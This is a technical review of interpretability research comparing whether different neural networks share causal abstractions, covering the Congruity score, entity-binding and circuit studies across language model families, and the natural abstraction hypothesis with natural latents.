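The theory behind Congruity depends on how different the implementations of one interpretation can be. Sun and Toneva call the largest distance between any two of them the interpretive compression, κ. κ is 0 if only one circuit implements the interpretation. It is greatest for a model with no intermediate variables and no limit on the alignment map, because every network that gives the right answers then implements that model.

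To find the distance between two interpretations, d_interp, we take each implementation of either one and measure how far it is from the nearest implementation of the other. The largest of these distances is d_interp. Sun and Toneva prove an upper bound on it:

$$d_{\text{interp}}\le \kappa_1+\kappa_2+2\omega+d_{\text{repr}}+\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta.$$

In words, two networks with similar activity have similar interpretations, provided that the other terms are small. They come from the theorem's assumptions:

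- The networks' outputs differ by less than Δ.
- Linear maps can turn each layer's activity into the network's output, and the output back into the activity, with an error below δ₁ in the first network and δ₂ in the second.
- The recorded activity reveals the relevant parts of the circuit with an error below ω.
- Some circuit built from the first network's variables implements the second interpretation and meets the same standard as the first network.

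The compression terms make the bound weaker for more abstract interpretations. An explanation that leaves out a lot of detail has many implementations, so κ is large and similar activity guarantees little.

The lower bound is meant to provide the converse, that networks with very different activity can't have nearly equivalent interpretations. If the distance between the interpretations is less than ε, then

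$$\varepsilon\ge\frac{d_{\text{repr}}-(\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta)}{L+1}.$$

Here L limits how much a change in the first network's circuit can change its recorded activity. The bound doesn't restrict ε, because ε can't be negative and the numerator is never above 0. A lemma in the paper's appendix proves, from the same assumptions, that d_repr is never more than δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. Sun and Toneva describe similar activity as both necessary and sufficient for equivalence, but this theorem doesn't establish that it is necessary.

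The lemma also limits how useful the upper bound can be. Even if two networks' activity matches perfectly (d_repr = 0), the bound still includes δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ, which is at least as large as any d_repr the assumptions allow.

The problem is the assumption about layers, which N1 shows is hard to meet. N1 outputs 9 both when its middle layer is (0, 9) and when it is (9, 0). A map from the output to the middle layer must give the same answer in both cases, so it is off by at least 6.4 in one of them. If δ₁ were small, the output would nearly determine the middle layer, which could then hold little extra information, such as the intermediate values that distinguish H1 from H2. The assumption is more reasonable for language models, whose outputs contain more information about earlier layers because they include a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens.

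A third theorem is meant to connect these distances to Congruity by bounding how often a network's own variant will be closer. It can't be right as stated, because it allows a margin of any size, and a large enough margin implies that a network's own variant is always closer, even when both networks come from the same set. The argument works if the distance between the interpretations exceeds the compression by at least twice the margin. That agrees with the permutation experiment, where very different algorithms were easy to tell apart.

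### What the score depends on

Congruity doesn't require an explanation of a network's circuit, but the experimenter has to know which parts lie outside it. Sun and Toneva say this is easier than finding the smallest circuit, because one can test each part separately and fast approximate methods exist. But parts that are unimportant separately may be important together. If either of two heads can do a job when the other is missing, testing them separately will make both look unimportant, even though removing both breaks the circuit. The altered network might still give the right answer by some other route, but it would then no longer implement the original algorithm. In the experiment on names, Sun and Toneva could rely on published circuits for both families, so they haven't shown how well the method works on a behaviour that nobody has studied in detail.

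Altering the parts outside a circuit also produces only a small fraction of the possible implementations. If we add idle neurons to N1 and change their activity, we get many variants, but each still stores a + b in the first neuron. None stores it at an angle, as N3 does, or has a different number of layers. Sun and Toneva argue that every implementation should be reachable through some intervention on the network. That is true if an intervention may rewrite the whole network, but not if it must leave the circuit unchanged.

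The amount of variety among the variants affects the score, because the distance between networks is judged only against the distance between variants. N1 and N3 have no idle parts, so every variant is identical to its original and the distance between variants is 0. The distance between N1 and N3 is also 0, because a rotation turns one into the other. The algorithm counts a tie as a win for the network's own variant, so both comparisons add 1 in every round, and the networks get the lowest possible score, 0, even though they share H1 exactly. Exact ties are unlikely in a language model, but if the variants barely differ, a network trained from another seed will almost always look farther away. More drastic alterations would raise the score without making the two networks more alike.

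The distance also assumes that equivalent networks have activity related by a linear map. N5 and N6, which store a count as n and n², share a variable but will look different. Doubling the activity in N1's middle layer and halving the weights that read it would leave the algorithm unchanged, but the distance would be above 0 because the formula's maps can't stretch activity. Rescaling the activity first would fix that. The limit on stretching is still useful, because when a layer has more than 200 neurons, an unrestricted linear map can fit 200 sentences perfectly whether or not the networks are alike. Sun and Toneva note that the framework permits more flexible comparisons, but these would make false matches easier, as more flexible alignment maps do.

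Several explanations can fit the same network, a problem called non-identifiability. Congruity avoids one consequence of this, because it lets us compare networks without choosing an explanation for each. For example, we could compare two of the recurrent counting networks without deciding between Up-Down and Up-Up.

The experimenter still has to choose a level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that if any level is allowed, all networks with the same outputs become equivalent. As part of the proof, they join two such networks into a larger one that runs both and averages their outputs. Each original is then a causal abstraction of the larger network, so joining N1 and N2 produces a network that both H1 and H2 describe. In Congruity, the level depends entirely on which alterations the experimenter treats as harmless. A high score therefore suggests that two networks are alike at some level of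 detail, but possibly nobody knows which one.

Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the score doesn't explain either network. A researcher still has to work out what one network computes, and can then use interchange interventions to check whether the same high-level model fits the other.

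## Language models of different families and sizes

Researchers have also taken a hypothesis about one pretrained language model and tested it on others. The widest such test concerns a simple skill, remembering which things go together. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model should answer "Ann". In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how nine models do this. The models came from Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families and had between 2 and 72 billion weights.

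### Three ways to look up an answer

Earlier studies had mostly concluded that language models look up such answers by position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared this idea with two others, treating each as a small causal model with one intermediate variable. For the question "What does Tim love?", the mechanisms work as follows:

- The positional mechanism stores the position of the clause about Tim, then fetches the food or drink in that clause.
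- The lexical mechanism stores the name "Tim", then fetches whatever is bound to Tim.
- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself, then fetches that item if it is in the list.

The reflexive mechanism is necessary because of the order in which the model reads words. To answer "Who loves tea?" lexically, a model would have to find a name that it had labelled with "tea". But in "Tim loves tea", "Tim" comes before "tea", and a transformer of this kind can't send information back to an earlier word. It can instead store a pointer to Tim at the word "tea". When the question mentions tea, the model retrieves that pointer and follows it to Tim.

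All three mechanisms give the same answer to an ordinary question. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues paired lists like these:

| Clause | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They ran a model on the source, recorded its activity at the last word of the prompt, and put that activity into the base run. If the activity carries a position, that position is the second clause, so the model should answer "jam". If it carries the name "Ann", the answer should be "ale", which is what Ann loves in the base list. If it carries a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If it carries nothing relevant, the model should still answer "tea".

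An answer of "pie" could also mean that the source run had already worked out its answer and the swap copied it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this with a source in which Ann loves cod, which is not in the base list. Gemma-2-2B did not answer "cod" after a swap at the usual layer, but it did after a swap one layer later. So the earlier layer held something that works only when the item is in the base list, as a pointer would.

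### The same pattern in nine models

In lists of 20 clauses, position determined Gemma-2-2B's answers near the beginning and end but only about 20% of them in the middle. Many of the other answers came from clauses close to the right position, as if the positional signal were imprecise. The reflexive and lexical mechanisms compensated for this. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the requested item came first in its clause, and the lexical mechanism mattered most when it came last.

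This probably explains why studies of very short lists found only a positional mechanism, because a list of two or three clauses has almost no middle. It also fits the uneven results that *Bucketing the Good Apples* reported for a positional hypothesis about the same model.

All nine models showed the same overall pattern on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians at a festival. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B also showed it on eight more tasks. Within the Qwen family, position had more influence in larger models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that language models have a universal strategy for this kind of problem.

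Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a very simple alignment map in these experiments. They replaced all the activity at the last word, in the last layer before the answer appeared, so there was no learned map that could have done the computation itself. However, the swaps moved all three variables together, so they show that the activity carries three kinds of information, but not that a model keeps them in separate subspaces.

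### One equation, refitted for each network

To describe how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a causal model that contains all three. After a swap, let i_P, i_L and i_R be the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. Clause i then gets the score

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}[i=i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}[i=i_R].$$

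The positional term is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on i_P's position in the list. The other two terms each add a bonus to a single clause. The scores, converted into probabilities, predict how often the network will choose each clause.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report 95% agreement between this model and Gemma-2-2B on the music task. This figure is not an IIA but a measure of similarity between two probability distributions, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. A model that gives every clause the same probability scores 0.50, and a purely positional model scores 0.44. The distributions are averages over 150 swaps, so the model predicts the network's tendencies, not its individual answers.

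The combined model was fitted to only two of the nine networks, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, with separate weights for each combination of network, task and position of the requested item in its clause. With 20 clauses, each fit has 44 adjustable parameters. The scores for Qwen were nearly as high as those for Gemma, from 0.92 to 0.95.

These weights are part of the high-level model's rules, so refitting them changes that model, whereas refitting an alignment map does not. Gemma and Qwen share three variables and a general form for the rule that combines them, but they have not been shown to share one causal model. Their similarity is like the weak universality that Chughtai and colleagues found in permutation networks.

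The fits also show how the networks differ. The table gives the similarity scores on the music task after removing one mechanism and refitting.

| Mechanisms in the model | Gemma, item first | Gemma, item last | Qwen, item first | Qwen, item last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| No positional | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| No lexical | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
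| No reflexive | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

When the requested item comes first, removing the reflexive mechanism lowers the score by 0.26 for Gemma but only 0.08 for Qwen. Both networks seem to have the mechanism, but Gemma depends on it much more. A stricter test, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't report, would use the weights learned from Gemma to predict Qwen's answers.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) proposed combining causal models in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers and tested how well models like H1 and H2 fitted it. The model that first adds the first two numbers, like H1, fitted better than those that start with another pair, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. None fitted fully in the middle layers, so they let different inputs follow different causal models,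 which covered more inputs at any given level of accuracy. But the more freedom a combined model has, the less evidence there is of a shared abstraction when two networks both fit it.

### Indirect object identification

Researchers have compared more language models on indirect object identification than on almost any other task. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should supply "Mary". A team traced the circuit for this in GPT-2 Small in 2022. As Merullo and colleagues summarise it, the circuit has three steps:

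1. Some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Inhibition heads pass on a signal to ignore John.
3. Mover heads look at the names in the sentence. Because of the signal, they attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Merullo and colleagues found all three steps in GPT-2 Medium as well. The main difference was in the "negative" mover heads, which make whatever they attend to less likely. In GPT-2 Small, these heads attend to all the names, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, one such head attends only to the second "John", and it affects the answer more than any other head does. A high-level model with one variable for the repeated name could fit both networks. A model that distinguishes between promoting Mary and demoting John might not. (Merullo and colleagues also report that two circuits share 78% of their heads, but those are circuits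 for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, not for one task in two networks.)

Tigges and colleagues followed the task through the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They started from the circuit in the smallest model and measured how much of the effect of each step of the circuit passed through the expected kinds of heads. Once the circuit had formed, the share was above 70% for the last step and generally above 50% for the others, at every model size and through the rest of training. The individual heads kept changing, though. One head in Pythia-160M began copying names after 4 billion training tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, and other heads took over.

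These results are good evidence that an algorithm can stay the same when the components that implement it change. But a score of 50% means that half the effect comes from somewhere else, so the models may still differ. The smallest model also lacked one type of head for detecting repeated names that the larger models had. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

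Both studies stayed within one family. Apart from Sun and Toneva's Congruity scores, comparisons of GPT-2 with Pythia on this task mostly draw on separate studies. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found circuits for the task in four families (GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama). With their best methods, they found circuits that closely reproduced each network's behaviour, but they didn't test whether the circuits worked in the same way.

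### Many circuits for one mechanism

Newer work casts doubt on how much comparing circuits can reveal. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The input is a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, then A B C, and the model should continue with D. Some versions of the task used rare words and others used common ones.

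They found circuits with an automated method that removes a connection if doing so barely changes the output. They ran it on each model three times for each of four word-frequency ranges and three times on a mixture, giving 75 circuits in all. The circuits for rare words were larger and contained different connections, so they looked specialised.

But circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections that appeared in most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activity between rare-word and common-word inputs also indicated that the network processed them in the same way. Even repeated runs on a single frequency range produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that a network has many redundant routes, and that the search keeps one of many equivalent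 sets of connections.

To check their tests, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference, so they could also have detected real specialisation in Pythia, at least in the connections between components.

If a single network can yield several circuits for one mechanism, finding different circuits in two networks is weak evidence that they use different algorithms. A fair comparison would first measure how much the circuits vary when the search is repeated on one network. The study compared circuits only within each model, so it doesn't show that the five Pythia models share a mechanism.

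Matching heads can also mislead in the other direction, because a circuit made of whole heads can seem to explain much more than the connections selected by the circuit search do. Studies such as those by Merullo and by Tigges compare whole heads, with all their outgoing connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all of a component's connections, instead of only the selected ones, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

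Some variation between circuits may still be real. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite 2026 work by Franco and others, who traced indirect object identification one sentence at a time in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Different sentence templates produced systematically different circuits in all three models. Franco's group didn't test whether those circuits could replace one another, so they may be equivalent too. If they aren't, comparing models on one template could miss differences that appear with another.

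### Mamba and transformers

GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma, Qwen and Llama are all transformers. Mamba instead carries a running state from word to word, without attention, rather like the recurrent networks that learned to count. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia-160M with a Mamba model that has 130 million weights.

Wang and colleagues first compared features using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. For each feature in Pythia, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens (words or parts of words). They made the same comparison between Pythia models with different seeds, and between two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model.

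| Source of the two sets of features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same Pythia model, two autoencoders | 0.806 |
| Two Pythia models with different seeds | 0.725 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia and random features | below 0.2 |

The autoencoders themselves caused the largest loss, lowering the average from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Changing the seed lowered it by another 0.081, and changing the design as well lowered it by only 0.044 more, to 0.681. Without these comparisons, 0.681 could easily have looked like evidence of a large difference between the designs. These scores measure only correlation.

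Wang and colleagues also studied induction, the ability to predict B after A when the text has already contained A followed by B. They found that Mamba's induction circuit has a similar structure to a transformer's, but Mamba often stores information about a word when it reads the next word, because one of its components mixes neighbouring positions. A high-level model that looks up what followed A last time could describe both circuits if it doesn't specify where the information is stored. In the counting task, however, recurrent networks kept a running total while small transformers recalculated it. Different architectures may be more likely to share a method for looking something up than for keeping a total.

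### Arithmetic

Evidence about how language models add is less consistent. *Arithmetic in the Wild* describes one network, Llama-3.1-8B, in detail. When asked which month is six months after August, Llama first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. The researchers showed this by swapping activity between tasks. Llama answered a question about months with "February" when given activity from "6 + 8 =", and it completed an unrelated sum with 14, or occasionally 114, when given activity from the August question. Swaps from months into sums produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

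In Llama, most of the addition happens in 28 neurons in one layer. Different groups of these neurons compute the sum's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Switching off all 28 reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Llama also uses them for calculations with months, weekdays and hours, so several tasks share this mechanism within a single network. The researchers say they can't assume that other models have it. They cite studies that found similar periodic number features elsewhere, which is evidence for shared features but not for a shared algorithm.

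Mueller and colleagues tested a different account of addition on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Their high-level model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to, with a variable for whether to carry a 1. In 17 + 25, for example, the carry is 1. Replacing it with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. DAS reached an IIA of 65% on Llama in its best layer, which Mueller and colleagues call only a faint sign of success. It reached 35% on Gemma, no better than chance.

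They suggest that the difference arises because Llama reads a number such as 25 as one unit, while Gemma reads it digit by digit. It is also possible that neither network has a carry variable, or that the variable is stored non-linearly. *Arithmetic in the Wild* makes it plausible that Llama has none. If Llama computes the sum's remainder for each period directly, it does not need to carry. The remainders would then be better variables to look for in both networks.

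### The same causal models on several networks

Some of the benchmark's other causal models are more successful than the one for carrying. In its multiple-choice task, a question states that a box is brown and asks for its colour, with four lettered options. The high-level model stores the position of the right option, from 1 to 4, and then fetches the letter at that position. Another task asks about a city's continent, country or language, and its high-level model has a variable for each. The table gives the IIAs, in per cent, that DAS reached in each network's best layer.

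| Variable | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, colour questions | 93 | 91 | 100 |
| Position of the right option, science questions | 88 | 84 | not tested |
| Continent of a city | 85 | 83 | not tested |
| Country of a city | 67 | 64 | not tested |
| Language of a city | 70 | 70 | not tested |
| Carry in a sum | 35 | 65 | not tested |

These results come closer to the strict definition of a shared abstraction than the entity-binding results do, because the high-level model stayed the same and only the alignment map was refitted. The swaps were not quite the same for both networks, because Mueller and colleagues dropped the examples that each network got wrong. If they had been the same, Gemma and Llama would have to agree on at least 84% of the swaps for the position variable on colour questions. The scores are lower outside the best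 layers, and the three in the first row average 77, 77 and 78 across layers.

The multiple-choice model is also coarse. It doesn't specify how a network works out which option is right, which is most of what the science questions require. Four options are also an easy case for a positional mechanism. The entity-binding results suggest that position would describe the same networks much less accurately if they had to choose from 20 options.

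The benchmark also does not include a rival causal model for each task. An earlier study, *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), did include rivals, but it tested only one network, the 7-billion-weight Alpaca. Alpaca had to say whether a price was between two limits. Two causal models that compare the price with the limits fitted about as well as Alpaca's own accuracy allowed, at around 85%. Two others, one of which stores the midpoint between the limits, peaked at about 72%, compared with about 60% for a random rotation. Applying that design to Gemma, Llama and Qwen would give much better evidence that they share an algorithm.

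*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entrants substantially improved the benchmark's scores for locating variables by using non-linear maps. These maps may have found variables that a rotation misses, but non-linear maps can also fit untrained networks. The new scores therefore need to be compared with scores from untrained networks before anyone uses them to argue that networks are alike.

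### Models that differ only in seed

Most of these studies used only one training run of each pretrained model, so they can't separate differences between families from differences between seeds. Gemma-2-2B may depend more on reflexive lookup than Qwen2.5-7B because of its design or data, but a second Gemma trained from another seed might differ from the first by just as much.

Training a language model many times is expensive, but *PolyPythias* (2025) provides a public set of repeated runs. It added 45 training runs to the Pythia models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. The researchers compared the models' performance, internal representations and weights throughout training and found them stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

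*Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (Trott, 2025) measured how strongly each attention head attends to the previous word in nine seeds of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Seeds of the same size developed heads that attend strongly to the previous word at very similar points in training. Development was also fairly well aligned across sizes, but larger models developed these heads earlier and faster, and their best heads attended to the previous word more strongly.

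Trott points out that he measured only where the heads attend, and that testing what they do would take a causal intervention. Attending to the previous word is also one of the simplest things a head can learn, so it is a good first case for comparison, but agreement on it is little evidence of agreement on more complicated algorithms.

He also argues that researchers should say in what respect two circuits are "the same". Circuits might match in function, in when they develop, in which layers they occupy, in how they connect to other components, or in their weights. Networks that share a causal abstraction match in function and, if the high-level model has several variables, in how those variables depend on each other. They could still differ in all the other respects.

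The Pythia seeds would allow the kind of count that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues made for permutation networks. An experimenter could fix two rival high-level models of indirect object identification, then test both with DAS on all ten seeds at each size. No one seems to have published such an experiment on pretrained language models.

### Shared text, design and teachers

Language models from different companies are not independent samples either. All the standard Pythia models and the Mamba model that Wang and colleagues compared with Pythia learned from the Pile, a public collection of text, and they split text into tokens in the same way. The comparison is therefore a good test of whether architecture matters, but it can't show whether the same features would appear in models trained on different data.

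Meta, Google and Alibaba haven't released the full training data for Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. But all three companies used large amounts of public web text, so many of the same pages probably appear in each training set. The models' designs are also similar, since all three families are transformers that process text from left to right and encode word positions in much the same way.

Some models also learn from other models, which is called distillation. Google trained the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights to match a larger model's predictions instead of training them only on the text. If one of them works the same way as its teacher, it may have learned the method from the teacher rather than independently.

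The nine models in the entity-binding study are therefore closer to three independent cases than to nine, and even those three share much of their design and probably much of their training text. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for Pythia. This overlap may not matter to a researcher who wants to explain the next Llama or Gemma model, which will probably share it too. It matters much more to anyone who wants to use the models' agreement as evidence about the structure of the world.

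## What agreement among networks says about the natural abstraction hypothesis

Suppose an experimenter finds that several networks share an abstraction and wants to use this as evidence about the world. The argument would go like this:

1. The networks really do share the abstraction.
2. They learned it independently of each other.
3. Neither the task nor the test forced them to agree.
4. So the structure of the world explains the agreement, and other kinds of learner should arrive at the same abstraction.

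Each of the three premises faces a serious objection, and the conclusion could still be false if all of them were true.

### Whether the networks agree

An experimenter can rule out most false fits by using rival models, untrained copies and held-out inputs, so doubts about the test needn't invalidate it. The bigger problem is that the evidence for universality is mixed, as Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) said in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work. Image classifiers often learn to classify examples in a similar order, but McCoy, Min and Linzen found in 2019 that separate training runs of BERT generalised differently to new tasks.

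How much networks agree also depends on how one measures it. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a few studies found more similarity among powerful models than among weak ones. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola turned this pattern into the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks trained on large and diverse data tend to converge on the same representations. Mineault (2026) explains in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that the hypothesis is appealing because a dense enough sample of reality should be compatible with only one geometry.

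But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that overall similarity no longer rose systematically with scale once they calibrated the measure. Agreement about neighbours (which items a network represents as close to each other) still rose. Two large models might both represent cats as close to dogs but differ in how they represent the relation between animals in general and vehicles.

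### Whether they learned independently

Language models from different companies learn from overlapping text, most of it written by people. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that current AI systems are converging on "the statistical signature of the human-scale world", as human instruments and theories record it. If so, the abstractions these models share partly reflect how people measure and describe the world.

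One reply is that shared data is still data about the world. People write about apples because apples exist, and the concept would not have lasted if it were useless. I find this half convincing as an argument for natural abstractions, but the evidence it relies on is human success with the concept. A network that learns the concept from human text adds little to that evidence because it isn't an independent source.

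Agreement between networks is stronger evidence for the hypothesis when the networks take different kinds of input. According to the Russian technology site Ferra.ru, researchers who compared 59 scientific models found noticeable similarity between models given molecules as strings of text and models given the positions of atoms in space. But the similarity depended more on the training data than on the architecture, and the researchers warned that the models might all have learned the same mistaken shortcut.

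### Whether something else forced the agreement

Networks can agree because the high-level model is coarse, because their design leaves only one workable method, or because they were trained in similar ways. In *How are linear representations learned* (2026), researchers trained small image networks on a task about the shape and colour of objects. By their measure, the last layer became less abstract when the starting weights were larger, and more abstract when the network had more layers. So two teams may get similar abstractions partly because they chose similar depths and starting weights.

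The best evidence against this worry comes from *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. Among its 162 models, differences in architecture, training objective, data, size and performance did not explain which dimensions were universal. The universal dimensions were easier to interpret, and models with more of them better predicted human similarity judgments and activity in macaque visual cortex. But this evidence doesn't show how the models use what they represent.

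Some pressures are so general that they don't count against the conclusion. Chan, Lang and Jenner report that Wentworth's hypothesis covers "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which would include both brains and neural networks. A commenter on Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) pointed out that training by small steps can feasibly find a complicated solution only by building it in pieces that each improve the result a little. If networks agree because of that constraint, rather than because they all have eight layers, their agreement is the kind Wentworth predicts.

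### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of the hypothesis precise. They consider two parts of the world that a learner can observe, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of gas in a box. The learner explains how the two are related using a latent variable, Λ, which it infers instead of observing. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

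**Mediation:** Anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁. In symbols,

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

**Redundancy:** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. Either chunk is enough to estimate it accurately, and given the temperature, the chunks' other details are roughly independent because molecular collisions are chaotic. The velocity of a single molecule fails the redundancy condition because it can't be worked out from the chunk that doesn't contain the molecule.

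The main theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two variables, X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂, but Alice doesn't know which one Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

Suppose Alice's variable is natural. Then X₁ and X₂ each determine it, so it contains only information that they share. Bob's variable mediates between X₁ and X₂, so all the information they share passes through it. Bob's variable must therefore determine Alice's.

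For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable. Either one mediates trivially, because someone who already knows it learns nothing more from looking at it again. If Alice's variable is to be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each one's variable is a function of the other's.

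Real cases are approximate, so the theorem also has a version with errors. It measures them by entropy, H, which is the uncertainty that remains about a variable, in bits. With two observed parts, the bound is

$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)\le \varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where the two terms on the right are the errors in mediation and redundancy. For example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches. Whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias can tell which side was more common, with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

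### Natural latents in the adding and counting tasks

The theorem applies to a trained network if everything the network uses from X₁ to predict X₂ passes through one layer. If the predictions are perfect, that layer mediates between X₁ and X₂, so it must contain enough information to work out any natural latent they have.

For a network that receives the digits a, b and c all at once, X₁ is the three digits and X₂ is their total, which is also the natural latent. N1, which stores a + b, and N2, which stores b + c, both contain the total, so the theorem is no more help in choosing between them than a causal model with no intermediate variables.

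The result is different for a network that reads the digits in order and can carry forward only its current state. After two digits, X₁ is the pair (a, b), and X₂ is c together with the total. If the digits are random and independent, S = a + b is a natural latent, because it can be calculated from X₁ by adding or from X₂ by subtracting c from the total, and knowing it makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Every such network that adds perfectly must therefore contain S in some form.

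In the counting networks' task, Count is a natural latent between the past and the future of the sequence because, after the trigger, the tokens so far and the remaining tokens each determine how many responses are still to come. A recurrent network's hidden state is its only link to the past, so any GRU or LSTM that solves the task must contain Count. The theorem doesn't require the two-layer transformers to contain Count, since they recompute the total from earlier tokens.

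This pattern fits a suggestion by Wentworth and Lorell that systems will often represent natural latents if their bandwidth is limited somewhere between what they observe and what they predict. But it is weak evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the task and design together force any successful recurrent network to show this pattern.

### Information and computation

A natural latent concerns the information that two parts of the world share, while a causal abstraction concerns how a network computes its output, and either can be present without the other.

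GRUs that used the same token for demonstration and response had to contain Count, like the others, but Grant and colleagues could locate it reliably only with an invertible linear map, not with a rotation. The theorem guarantees that the information is there, but not that a particular kind of map can find it. A network might also carry a natural latent in neurons that no later layer uses, as the adding network N4 does with b.

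Conversely, N1 and N3 receive all three digits at once, so the only natural latent between input and output is the total. Yet both networks use the variable S, when they could have used T just as well. A shared causal abstraction may therefore reflect a common way of computing that nothing in the data requires.

Chan, Lang and Jenner give an extreme example of the difference. Cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If one learner stores x and another stores the output of such a function applied to x, they have the same information, but neither the second learner nor anyone studying it can feasibly recover x. The definition of a natural latent still treats the two variables as equivalent. The proof that any algorithm fits almost any network when the alignment map is unrestricted has the same weakness, because both results guarantee that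 a translation exists without limiting how hard it is to carry out.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth lists natural representations among the next problems to solve, because the theory of natural latents covers the information that systems need to pass around but offers much less on how to represent it. Interchange interventions with simple maps could help, since they test whether networks hold a quantity in a form that their later layers can use.

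### The 2023 critique

Chan, Lang and Jenner split the natural abstraction hypothesis into two claims that people often conflate. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that these abstractions are functions of information that appears in many places. The theorems concern the second claim, while comparisons of networks mostly concern the first.

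They also pointed out that the universality hypothesis includes the claim that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, which earlier summaries had left out. For example, one learner could track a gear's rotation speed and temperature separately, while another tracked only some weighted sum of them. If every weighting were equally good, the possible abstractions would form a continuous range, and two learners would be unlikely to pick the same one. The hypothesis therefore requires learners to settle on speed and temperature rather than mixtures of them. As of 2023, no theorem supported this claim.

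The counting networks show how hard the natural abstraction hypothesis would be to test. Count is a mixture of Demo Count and Resp Count, and all three fitted the recurrent networks with a linear alignment map. A test with such a map therefore can't reveal which mixture a network "really" uses.

Another objection is that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into parts. In an example from the critique, two particles are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right. Physicists describe pairs of particles either by their two positions or by their centre of mass and the distance between them. The two positions share redundant information, because either one reveals which side the particles are on, but the centre of mass and the distance share none.

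The adding task has the same problem. S is a natural latent when the variables are split into {a, b} and {c, total}, but T = b + c is the natural latent instead when they are split into {b, c} and {a, total}.

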